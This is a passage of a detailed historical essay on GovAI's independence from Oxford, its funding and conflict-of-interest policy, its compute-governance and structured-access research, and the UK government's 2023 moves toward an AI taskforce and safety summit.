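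The new advisory board had five members: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. Ord was a philosopher at FHI, and Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. McCauley and Toner were directors of OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT a year later. Counting Dafoe, three of the five advisers had a formal role at a leading AI developer.

GovAI was not yet a registered charity when it left the university in 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending GovAI its legal status and taking responsibility for its money. According to a later GovAI policy page, the sponsor was Effective Ventures, and GovAI was under the authority of that charity's trustees until it could register on its own. This continued legal dependence may be why some accounts date GovAI's independence to 2023.

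GovAI also kept ties to Oxford after becoming independent. It worked in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and at the relaunch Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI, where he led the AI governance team.

### Who paid for it

By the end of 2021 GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the coming years. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022), a user-edited reference page, lists totals for three funders as of July 2022.

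| Funder | Total by July 2022 | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Nearly $3 million | $450,000 in 2020, and $2,537,600 for building the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $600,000 | Two rounds of grants in 2021 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | Over $170,000 | A grant from its Long-Term Future Fund in July 2021 |

Open Philanthropy gave about four fifths of the money in this table. Its two amounts come from its own list of grants and add up to $2,987,600, so the users' total is correct. The 2020 grant paid for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher while GovAI was still at Oxford. Open Philanthropy paid it through an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. FHI's freeze on fundraising began the same year, and GovAI's supporters may have used the charity to avoid going through the university, though the grant page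 gives no reason for the arrangement.

The table omits the Center for Emerging Risk Research and a donor who gave through an organisation called Effective Giving. GovAI first published this donor's name and then removed it. When a reader of the 2021 annual report asked about the donor, GovAI replied that it was a non-profit that preferred to stay anonymous and whose funding came from outside the AI industry, which outsiders have to take on trust. If all the money in the table except the 2020 grant arrived during 2021, these two funders gave at most about $500,000 of the $3.8 million.

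GovAI's funding sources were also closely connected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who occasionally visited FHI. Effective Altruism Funds was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was also GovAI's legal sponsor. Leaving Oxford therefore made GovAI more dependent on a small group of donors who shared its view of which risks mattered most.

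### The objection to a DeepMind co-leader

In a comment on the announcement, a forum user called "ofer" asked whether GovAI would keep studying how states might regulate AI companies. New AI rules could change Alphabet's share price, and ofer wrote that if a DeepMind employee was to co-lead GovAI, there was "seemingly a severe conflict of interest" in anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulation. Ofer quoted the questions about state control of AI companies in Dafoe's research agenda and asked how Dafoe's new job would affect that part of it.

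The comment also wrongly said that Alphabet had a legal obligation to try to maximise its share price. Ofer withdrew that claim in January 2022 after looking into it further. Ofer then posted the available evidence, including Alphabet's rule that each senior vice-president must own at least $6 million of its shares, and warned that this was an amateur analysis. The objection still holds, because people can find it awkward to recommend strict rules for their employer even if they have no legal duty to raise its share price.

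Markus Anderljung, who was helping to set up the new organisation, replied that the concern was important and that GovAI would continue to study regulation. He wrote that most of its work had been foundational, but that in the past year or two it had produced more research that could give policymakers concrete advice. He called its policy work "fairly (small c) conservative", since it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation and had seldom praised particular companies. He listed several papers as a sample, including *AI Policy Levers*. *AI Policy Levers* reviews the US government's existing legal powers over AI and assesses how plausibly officials could use each one, but does not argue for using them.

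This defence was weaker than it may have seemed. Ofer was worried about silence as well as bias, and a habit of not recommending more regulation would suit an AI company. The papers also predated Dafoe's move, so they showed that GovAI had been cautious without pressure from DeepMind, but not how it would behave under such pressure.

GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, so Anderljung listed measures it would probably adopt. No one sector, whether industry, policy or academia, would have a majority on the board. People would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, for example if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. He also expected most of GovAI's collaborators to work for, and answer to, other employers.

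### Whether the policy answered it

The later version of GovAI's policy gives Garfinkel the final say within the organisation. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must not take part in the decision, and those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions on it either. The ban on offering opinions matters because a founder can influence a decision without voting on it.

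GovAI also does not accept donations from for-profit organisations. The policy first excluded donations from "private companies", and ofer asked whether this included publicly traded companies such as Alphabet. The new wording made clear that it did. But GovAI kept the word "currently", although ofer had recommended a permanent ban because even the hope of future funding can affect judgement. The rule also does not cover individual donors who own shares in AI companies.

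The policy dealt with most of the objection about money. It was also a reasonable answer for single decisions with an obvious conflict, such as the ranking in Anderljung's example. But the choice of what to study usually comes out of many conversations about which projects look promising, whom to hire and which conclusions are worth publishing, and nobody withdraws from all of these. The policy also leaves open who decides whether a conflict is moderate or strong, and GovAI did not commit to publishing a record of withdrawals that outsiders could check.

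The advisory board was also a difficulty, because Dafoe chaired it while working for DeepMind. Its recommendations were not binding, but GovAI had committed to following them, and the plan was for the board to become GovAI's trustees once GovAI had registered as a charity. Trustees normally appoint a charity's director and can dismiss them. Under this plan, independence would have increased Dafoe's formal power over GovAI, provided he stayed on the board.

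There was an argument for having Dafoe on the board. Leung had said in 2018 that any plan for governing AI had to consider the companies, and somebody inside DeepMind would know which safeguards a developer could put into practice. But GovAI could have learned this by talking to him, without making him chair. An undated profile by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), *Allan Dafoe*, still calls him a board member, but by 2026 GovAI's own website listed him only as an affiliate. Making him only an affiliate comes much closer to meeting ofer's objection than the policy did, but GovAI had not done this when it relaunched.

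None of this proves that DeepMind influenced what GovAI published. The better test is whether GovAI later proposed rules that would burden AI developers, and its work on regulation from 2022 onwards provides that evidence.

### What happened to FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was already in trouble when GovAI left it. The Faculty of Philosophy imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to FHI's closing statement. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), for which the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff. The freeze had occasional exceptions, but FHI had to negotiate each one.

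Staff blamed the university's slow procedures. They invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough reports a more serious case from the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

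FHI was partly responsible. Its former manager Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". It once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound to colleagues. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter criticising Bostrom's management. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with large questions, survived in the same faculty, so it is hard to blame the rules alone. Still, almost all the detail comes from people who had worked at FHI. Oxford answered Ough's questions with a brief general statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment.

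In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Senior staff had meanwhile discussed appointing a chief executive, moving to the Faculty of Physics or one of the colleges, and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, in part because staff valued their connection with Oxford. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and had denied that its decision was connected with the email.

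### If GovAI had stayed

GovAI could hardly have reached 2023 in the same condition had it stayed in FHI. It could not have freely raised $3.8 million under a fundraising freeze, or hired the people the money was for. Kulveit's project is the closest comparison, because it too involved urgent advice, a willing funder and people from outside academia. FHI's director was also under suspension for most of the months in which the UK government set up its taskforce and began planning the summit.

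Researchers could still advise governments from inside Oxford. During the pandemic, FHI's staff provided forecasts and analysis to officials in several countries. In 2021 they helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and FHI could send junior researchers on secondment. A few well-known people at FHI could have written papers and spoken to ministers in 2023 much as they had before, but they would have found it far harder to build a policy team or train many newcomers.

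GovAI might have been better off in another part of Oxford, but FHI's failed attempt to move to physics suggests that a transfer would have been slow at best. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative did not yet exist in 2021. It lists Dafoe as a visiting fellow while he works for Google DeepMind, so the university was willing to have him in a role that no research centre depended on.

When GovAI left Oxford, Leung and other former members already had the knowledge that would make them attractive to a government in 2023, and they would have had it wherever GovAI was based. Leaving mattered much more for the links to the British government that depended on GovAI as an employer with money to spend and staff to lend.

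## 2021 to 2022: from foundational research to policy advice

By the spring of 2022, a few months after its relaunch, GovAI was lending staff to the British government. Its research had also moved closer to questions an official might face: which legal powers a government already has over AI, how developers should share a risky model, and how an outsider could find out who is training one.

### Legal powers that already exist

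A new law can take years to pass, so a government that wants to act soon has to use the powers it already has. In *AI Policy Levers* (October 2021), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Anderljung and five colleagues surveyed some of the US government's existing powers. According to GovAI's summary, they also traced where each power came from and how officials had used it.

Export controls are an example of such a power. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods that companies may not send to certain countries without a licence, which the department can refuse. Officials can bring a chip under control by describing its performance in the list, without a vote in Congress. The October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China worked this way. They came a year after *AI Policy Levers*, but the US government had already used export controls against the Chinese company Huawei, so the timing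 is not evidence that officials got the idea from GovAI.

Existing legal powers often fit a new problem badly. An export control applies when something crosses a border, so it does little about a dangerous model that an American company trains and sells at home. Because the laws in question were American, a British official could borrow only the method and would have had to start from British statutes, such as the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block takeovers on security grounds.

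### Using a model without having a copy

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe asked when researchers should publish results that others might misuse. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) builds on the fact that a large model is a tool as well as information, so a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy.

If a laboratory open-sources a model, anyone can download a copy, as Shevlane explained in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for general readers. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers. Users send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answers. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way, so customers could build products on it without having a copy.

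The developer then needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people can do with the model, for example by blocking certain requests or closing the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Modification controls stop people from altering the model or working out its design to escape those limits. Use controls do little without them, since someone with a copy could retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Shevlane compared the arrangement with DNA synthesis, where a laboratory can order DNA from a specialist company, which can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen before filling the order.

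In *Future of Compute Review*, GovAI's evidence to a British government inquiry, Heim and Anderljung (2022) gave a more alarming example. Scientists had taken an AI system that searched for new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules, and reversed it to look for the most toxic ones. It proposed several that it predicted to be deadlier than publicly known chemical weapons. Heim and Anderljung wrote that if such a system ran behind an API, its provider could block every result above a chosen level of toxicity.

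The example supports structured access less than it seems to, because the scientists who reversed the setting were using their own system, and no API would have stopped them. Structured access protects the public only from misuse by a developer's customers, and only if the developer is careful and honest.

Shevlane himself discussed a similar objection, that structured access concentrates power. The company decides which uses are acceptable and can watch what its users do, while outsiders lose the chance to inspect the model's inner workings for faults. Heim and Anderljung's answer was that academics could also use APIs to test influential systems, such as the software that public bodies use to identify suspected tax fraud. That would work if the company or agency gave researchers enough access to find what it would prefer to hide, which a voluntary arrangement does not guarantee. In 2023,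 GovAI was still studying what kinds of access outside researchers would need.

### Why chips are easier to watch

Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed compute as one of the inputs to AI progress. By 2022 Heim was asking whether a government could use it to see and influence what AI developers were doing. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023), which Heim and Anderljung co-signed, gave the reason for this interest in compute: the hardware "is centralised, easily quantified, and hard to duplicate".

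Data and algorithms are information, so a developer can copy them in seconds without anyone noticing. A chip is a physical object that can do only one job at a time. Few companies are in the chip supply chain, and anyone can count chips and the hours they run. Counting data is less helpful because its quality also matters, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

Training Google's language model PaLM, for example, took more than 64 days on thousands of chips, and Heim had estimated on his own blog that the same work would have cost between $9 million and $23 million at cloud prices. If a start-up rented that much computing power, the cloud company would know how many chips it had supplied, for how long, and who was paying. Under a "know your customer" rule, like the one that makes banks check for money launderers, the company would have to find out who the start-up was and whether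 the work carried serious risks. Above a very high threshold, the start-up would also have to report the training run to the government, and perhaps one day apply for a licence. A university group training a small model would be far below the threshold.

The argument depends on compute being a fair guide to danger. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and more capable models have more uses, including harmful ones. Heim and Anderljung therefore expected the amount of compute to become an important factor in how strictly governments regulate a system.

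It also matters that so few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Heim and Anderljung cited an estimate that the compute used to train notable systems had grown 55 million times in twelve years, doubling about every six months. Dafoe's agenda had given a doubling time of three and a half months, but over a shorter period. Over the same twelve years, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled only every two and a half years, growing about 28 times. The remaining factor of roughly two million must have come mostly from developers spending more to use more chips for longer. Every system that had set a new compute record since 2016 came from a private laboratory. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would therefore affect a handful of companies.

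But the threshold would become outdated as algorithms improve, because developers could reach the same ability with fewer chips. A threshold that catches every dangerous model this year will miss some in a few years. Heim later wrote about this problem with two colleagues. Compute governance also cannot control a model once training is over, because the finished model is information and can be copied. The two proposals therefore depend on each other. A government can use compute to find where the most capable models are being made, and structured access can stop them from spreading afterwards.

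### The British record before ChatGPT

In June 2021, while GovAI was still preparing to leave Oxford, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published *Future Proof*. Its chapter on AI had six authors, including Leung, Anderljung and Ord. In its annual list of publications, GovAI summarised only work that its own people had led. It listed the chapter without a summary, which means GovAI counted it as a contribution to someone else's project. The government's National AI Strategy, published that September, committed ministers to the safe and responsible development of AI, but that aim is too general to trace to one chapter.

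GovAI's closest contact with the government in these years was a staff secondment. In GovAI's evidence to the compute inquiry on 5 August 2022, Anderljung declared that he was on a part-time secondment to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, a Cabinet Office team that looked for ways to use Britain's new freedom from EU rules. According to his GovAI staff profile, he was a Senior AI Policy Specialist and advised on the UK's regulatory approach to AI.

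Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher who wrote about AI regulation and company risk management, went too. The evidence for this is thinner and comes from a remark Anderljung made online in the summer of 2022. Anderljung wrote that the unit had borrowed both of them for a few months that spring to think about AI regulation, and that GovAI had thereby already contributed to the government's policy paper on the subject. He still described his own secondment as current in August, so it probably lasted longer than Schuett's. Neither was seconded to the Office for AI, the government's specialist unit, and the policy paper came from a different ministry.

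The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* on 18 July 2022. Under its proposals, existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, would apply a common set of principles in their own fields, trying guidance and voluntary measures first. Ministers proposed no new AI law or regulator. The department asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The EU had defined AI in detail in its draft law, but the department chose to describe AI's core characteristics and let each regulator work out the rest.

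The department and Schuett had fairly similar views on how to define AI. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, a 2023 journal article, he argued that lawmakers should not rely on the term "AI" to set a rule's scope, and should instead name the particular techniques, uses or abilities that create the risk. He may well have put this to officials that spring. But the department gave its own reason, that a fixed definition could hold back innovation, and a unit whose purpose was to find alternatives to EU law had little need for a GovAI researcher to suggest departing from the EU's definition.

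The department disagreed with GovAI on a more important point. It wanted to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". The financial regulator would oversee a bank's credit-scoring tool, and the medicines regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool. No regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model that had been trained but not yet applied to anything. Compute governance focuses on such models, identifying them by how much computing power went into them, before anyone knows what people will do with them. The department acknowledged that there might be gaps, for instance in giving developers reasons to put safety first, and promised a fuller White Paper. Two people on loan from GovAI had advised on the policy, but its central principle left little room for what GovAI was about to recommend.

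The regulator-led scheme was also hard for a small organisation to follow. A reader asked Anderljung how GovAI would keep up with finance, data protection, competition, consumer law and other areas. He replied that it would struggle to build expertise in all of them, though he expected it to respond to the policy paper.

On 1 August GovAI announced a three-person policy team led by Anderljung, with Schuett working on the governance of AI companies and Heim on compute. The team would study what governments and AI laboratories should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI, and leave most of the lobbying to others. One method was to start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective international treaty, and work backwards to what would have to happen first. The team also set out to study whether compute was an especially useful point of control.

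Four days later Heim and Anderljung sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review that largely turned the question into a recommendation. For the review, the government had asked a panel of experts what computing power Britain would need over the next decade. Much of the answer came from GovAI's earlier work on American policy. In April GovAI had urged the United States to offer researchers structured access to models through its planned national AI research resource, and in June Heim and Anderljung had commented on the American plans again. Two of the three government consultations that GovAI answered between May and August were American.

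The panel published its findings in March 2023 as the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*. Its ten recommendations relate to GovAI's five requests as follows.

| What Heim and Anderljung asked for | What the panel recommended |
|---|---|
| Consider how best to support academic AI research, whether with compute or with money | An AI Research Resource, to open by summer 2023 |
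| Encourage providers to offer models with a potential for misuse through structured access | Nothing |
| Let researchers outside the laboratories examine powerful or influential models | Compute for researchers, but no access to companies' models |
| Demand more safety review from projects that receive more public compute | Nothing |
| Work with allies to secure the supply of semiconductors | International collaboration, with joint research programmes as the chair's example |

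It is doubtful that GovAI's first request succeeded. Heim and Anderljung had asked whether researchers would do better with money to spend as they chose, including on staff or data, than with a national computing resource. They also listed arguments for compute that the panel should examine, such as the discount a single large buyer could negotiate. The panel and ministers chose compute, and the Chancellor soon afterwards confirmed around £900 million for a new supercomputer, according to the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*.

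The panel does not seem to have used GovAI's figures either. It said that the compute needs of the largest models had grown by a factor of 10 billion in ten years, about 180 times the growth that Heim and Anderljung had given for twelve years. The two estimates may cover different sets of models, but a panel that relied on GovAI's evidence would probably have noticed the difference and explained it.

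GovAI was not alone in its requests. Another group of AI governance specialists submitted *Future of compute review*, which called on the government to manage the risks of compute-intensive AI proactively. CLTR had also proposed tiered access, so if the panel had adopted the idea, nobody could have said with confidence whose evidence had persuaded it.

Heim and Anderljung left some questions blank, including whether Britain had particular strengths in compute or should develop any. They wrote more about AI in general than about Britain, as Dafoe had in his agenda. They declared that GovAI had no financial or other links to any company in the sector. The financial part is credible, because GovAI did not take company donations. But they named Google in their evidence as one of the AI developers that also sold cloud computing, and Dafoe was working for Google's sister company DeepMind. His job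 was a link to the sector, whether or not he had anything to do with the submission. It is unlikely to have troubled the panel, whose chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a vice-president of research at Google.

Heim and Anderljung replied publicly to the panel's findings with Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the AI Research Resource, which several of them had supported, but called the rest a missed opportunity. They wrote that the panel had conceded that compute-intensive AI posed "novel risks", but had given this one short paragraph and no practical recommendation. They asked again for tiered access and for academics to be able to use companies' models, and also called for the reporting of very large training runs and the "know your customer" rule. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot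 for reporting, because they believed several companies would agree to one.

GovAI published the reply by Whittlestone and colleagues with a note that the views in it were not GovAI's own. The reply is still the best indication of what GovAI's submission had achieved by March 2023, because two of the submission's writers complained in it that the government had passed over most of what they submitted. ChatGPT had by then been public for more than three months, and the signatories could cite it as something ordinary people had noticed. In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung had to make their case with PaLM and a drug-discovery program.

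### How a newcomer became an adviser

GovAI also trained researchers through a three-month fellowship in Oxford, for people at an early stage or from other fields. Each fellow worked on one project with a supervisor and had access to question-and-answer sessions, career advice and introductions to others in the field. Some extended earlier work, while others "ventured into entirely new intellectual territory", according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022).

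The programme had begun with four people and little structure. It took 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), and GovAI planned for 37 in 2024. GovAI had 25 staff in total in May 2024. Fellows who wanted to stay longer could apply to be Research Scholars, a one-year visiting position that 13 people held between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024. In early 2023 GovAI tried out an eight-week course for people working in American policy.

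GovAI's main evidence that the fellowship works is that participants said so in its surveys and that many found good jobs, some in government, including at AISI. Neither is strong evidence, because fellows who have just spent three months with helpful colleagues are likely to be grateful, and a selective programme will tend to choose people who would have done well anyway. It would be more useful to know what the fellowship gave them that they could not easily have got elsewhere.

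Heim's career suggests an answer. GovAI calls him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training. He came as a winter fellow with limited experience in the field, became a Research Scholar, and then joined the staff. But he already had a background in computer engineering, unlike most of GovAI's researchers, and could work out what a training run cost and how many chips it needed. He had lacked a policy question that this knowledge could answer, and GovAI had been asking about compute since Dafoe's agenda.

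Heim was still a Research Scholar when the British government called for evidence on compute. He wrote GovAI's response with Anderljung, who was working part-time in the Cabinet Office. Anyone can respond to a government consultation, but a submission from a known organisation is more likely to be read carefully. By then Heim had also joined an OECD expert group on AI and compute and helped write a report for it. Hardly anyone else in the field was working on compute, and each piece of work made him a more obvious person to ask for the next one.

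GovAI says that his work went on to shape AI policy in both Britain and the United States. For Britain before 2023, there is evidence only that he had given a detailed proposal to a government panel, which mostly left it out. But when officials wanted advice on compute a few months later, they knew he had already thought about it. By May 2024 he had left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, an American research institute, and remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

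## November 2022 to June 2023: why the UK government set up a taskforce

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister. By the end of June 2023 his government had promised £100 million to a taskforce on the kind of model behind ChatGPT, announced a global summit on AI safety, and appointed a taskforce chair who had publicly warned against rushing to build AGI. In March ministers mainly wanted Britain to have its own AI capability, but by June they were mainly talking about safety, so the original reasons for the taskforce may not explain what it became.

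### Light regulation and an early proposal for a summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives a detailed history of British AI policy in these years. The three researchers wrote it at GovAI, and Anderljung had advised the Cabinet Office on AI regulation in 2022, so they are not outside observers. But most of what they report comes from public documents, which readers can check.

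The House of Lords committee that had questioned Bostrom in October 2017 published its report in April 2018. The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that AI's real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its members worried more about biased algorithms, privacy and the market power of a few technology companies. They thought existing regulation was sufficient and asked only for a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when they used AI for significant or sensitive decisions.

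The peers also wanted Britain to bring countries together to discuss the ethical use of AI, and suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019, which did not happen. Ritchie and colleagues say the idea eventually led to the Bletchley summit, but they do not cite anyone in Sunak's government who took it from the Lords. The 2023 summit's subject was also much closer to the fears the peers had set aside.

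Later governments kept the same light approach. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators" but did not immediately turn the warning into policy. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 promised to consider rules that would apply across all sectors, and near the end it proposed future work on catastrophic risks. The 2022 policy paper still left AI to existing regulators. Johnson resigned that summer and his successor, Liz Truss, was in office for only 49 days, so Sunak had to produce the promised White Paper.

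In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, published the White Paper in March. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger 2024), a briefing for a discussion that GovAI held with the think tank Demos, lists the White Paper's five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. As in 2022, the government planned for existing regulators to apply the principles, at first without any new legal duty. Officials had called for evidence on the 2022 paper before writing the White Paper, so many organisations could claim to have influenced it.

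Donelan's department admitted that this scheme might not fit foundation models, which are large models trained on huge amounts of data that people can adapt to many tasks. But the department thought specific rules for them would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, objected that regulators would be left offering "toothless exhortation" and that nobody would regulate AI development where no regulator existed.

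### A taskforce for British capability

Earlier in March, before the White Paper, the government had already responded to ChatGPT by announcing a taskforce in its *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of its defence and foreign policy. RUSI, a London defence think tank, dates the update to 13 March on its web page *UK Integrated Review Refresh*.

In the Refresh, the UK government cited the launch of ChatGPT and Google's announcement of a rival, Bard, as signs of how powerful foundation models could be. The taskforce would bring together experts from government and industry, advise ministers directly, and advance "UK sovereign capability" in these models, which roughly means that Britain would not have to rely on foreign companies for them. The taskforce appears in the chapter on gaining an advantage over competitors, not the one on protecting the country from dangers, and the passage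 about it does not mention safety.

On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced the money in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. It would be spent on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce would copy the Vaccine Taskforce, which ministers regarded as one of the successes of the pandemic. According to the release, the likely gain to world GDP was 7% over a decade.

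The government now mentioned safety as well, largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public. Donelan went further and called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop". The Cabinet had discussed AI the week before, and ministers had agreed on regulation that would keep people safe without preventing innovation. Even so, Pieters (2023) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* and took the main motive to be faster economic growth. The forum's readers would have been among the first to welcome a taskforce on catastrophic risk.

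The best-documented advice behind this decision came from the AI Council, a committee of independent experts set up in 2019 to advise the government. In its April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, the council recalled that it had urged ministers in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, to build national capability in large language models. Three months later, the government announced a taskforce to do much the same thing.

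Others had asked for something similar. Adrian Joseph, a Council member and BT's chief data and AI officer, told MPs in February that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models, Tech Monitor reported. Mike Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute told the same publication that his institute had been calling for a sovereign AI capability for the past year, so its campaign began before ChatGPT, which probably made the request urgent.

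GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, is less likely to have had any part in the decision, because the company released it on 14 March, the day after the Refresh. The best-known public warnings about AI also came too late to have caused the decision. The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 appeared later in March.

A group led by Neil Lawrence wrote the Council's April briefing. Two of its other members, Wendy Hall and Nick Jennings, had appeared in Parliament alongside FHI's witnesses years earlier and had sounded less worried about AI than they did. In the briefing, the group wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans". The advisers with the strongest claim to have influenced the taskforce's creation therefore did not expect superintelligence soon.

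They nevertheless proposed something close to what the taskforce became. Their model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the United States founded in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in aviation. The committee's engineers and pilots tested aircraft that others had built, in wind tunnels and in flight, and it set the first national standards for how an aeroplane should handle. It later became a core part of NASA. The Council wanted a similar "proving ground" for AI, where public researchers would test private companies' models before anyone deployed them.

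The proving ground would have focused more on whether models worked reliably on national priorities such as healthcare than on whether they could cause a catastrophe. But its basic arrangement, a public body examining private companies' models, could have come from somewhere other than GovAI. The Council named the people who wrote its briefing and did not mention GovAI.

### From growth to safety

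Public alarm grew after the taskforce's announcement. Signatories of the pause letter included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, FHI's former manager Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a Commons debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks.

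On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) gives their joint statement. The National (2023) quoted a passage describing the risks as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government's announcements in March and April had not used such language.

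According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. If they did, this is the most direct advice on record for the summit, and it came from the companies that the summit would discuss. The evidence is second-hand, however, because Ritchie and colleagues rely on a 2024 press report. The executives also had a stake in the outcome, since a company that expects governments to act on AI may well prefer an international discussion, which takes years, to a national law.

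On 30 May the same three men signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in Washington on 7 June, and the government mentioned the experts' warning of the previous week in its press release. This is good evidence that the warning helped to justify the summit in public, but weaker evidence that it caused the summit, because governments rarely plan a world summit in a week and the executives had apparently raised the idea already.

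ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped to persuade President Biden that Britain should take a leading role on AI, with a global regulator based in the country and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Five days later, he planned to tell technology leaders he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

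The government named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair on 18 June in a press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and earlier in 2023 he wrote, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". He would report to Sunak and the Technology Secretary, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The release does not say who recommended him.

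The taskforce still had £100 million and ministers still compared it to the Vaccine Taskforce, but its main job before the summit would be safety research. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. In April the government had planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public services, so the emphasis had changed in less than eight weeks.

### Who changed Sunak's mind, if anyone did

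The strongest statement about Sunak's role comes from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which has no stake in AI policy. Former ministers must consult it before taking certain jobs, and in 2025 Sunak asked it about a paid role at Anthropic. Its letter of advice, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". The committee had to judge whether the job could look like a reward for his decisions in office, so it had good reason to establish which decisions were his. It also confirmed that he had met Amodei in the group meeting of May 2023, and reported his statement that he never met Anthropic one to one.

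The letter is limited evidence, because the committee relied on information from Sunak and the Cabinet Office and wrote about the summit, not the taskforce. Sunak could also have been the driving force and still have got the idea from somebody else. His interest accounts well for the ambition to host a summit and a regulator, and for the taskforce's direct access to him. It accounts less well for the policy's change of subject, because his government was already interested in AI in March, when it wrote about national capability. The warnings, and the meeting with the executives who endorsed them, came between the two versions of the policy.

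A summit on safety also suited Britain. DeepMind was based in London but belonged to an American company, and Britain could not match the United States or China in building models, but it could become a leader in testing them. Ministers could talk more about danger while still wanting growth, and Sunak's statement on Hogarth's appointment began with the economic opportunities.

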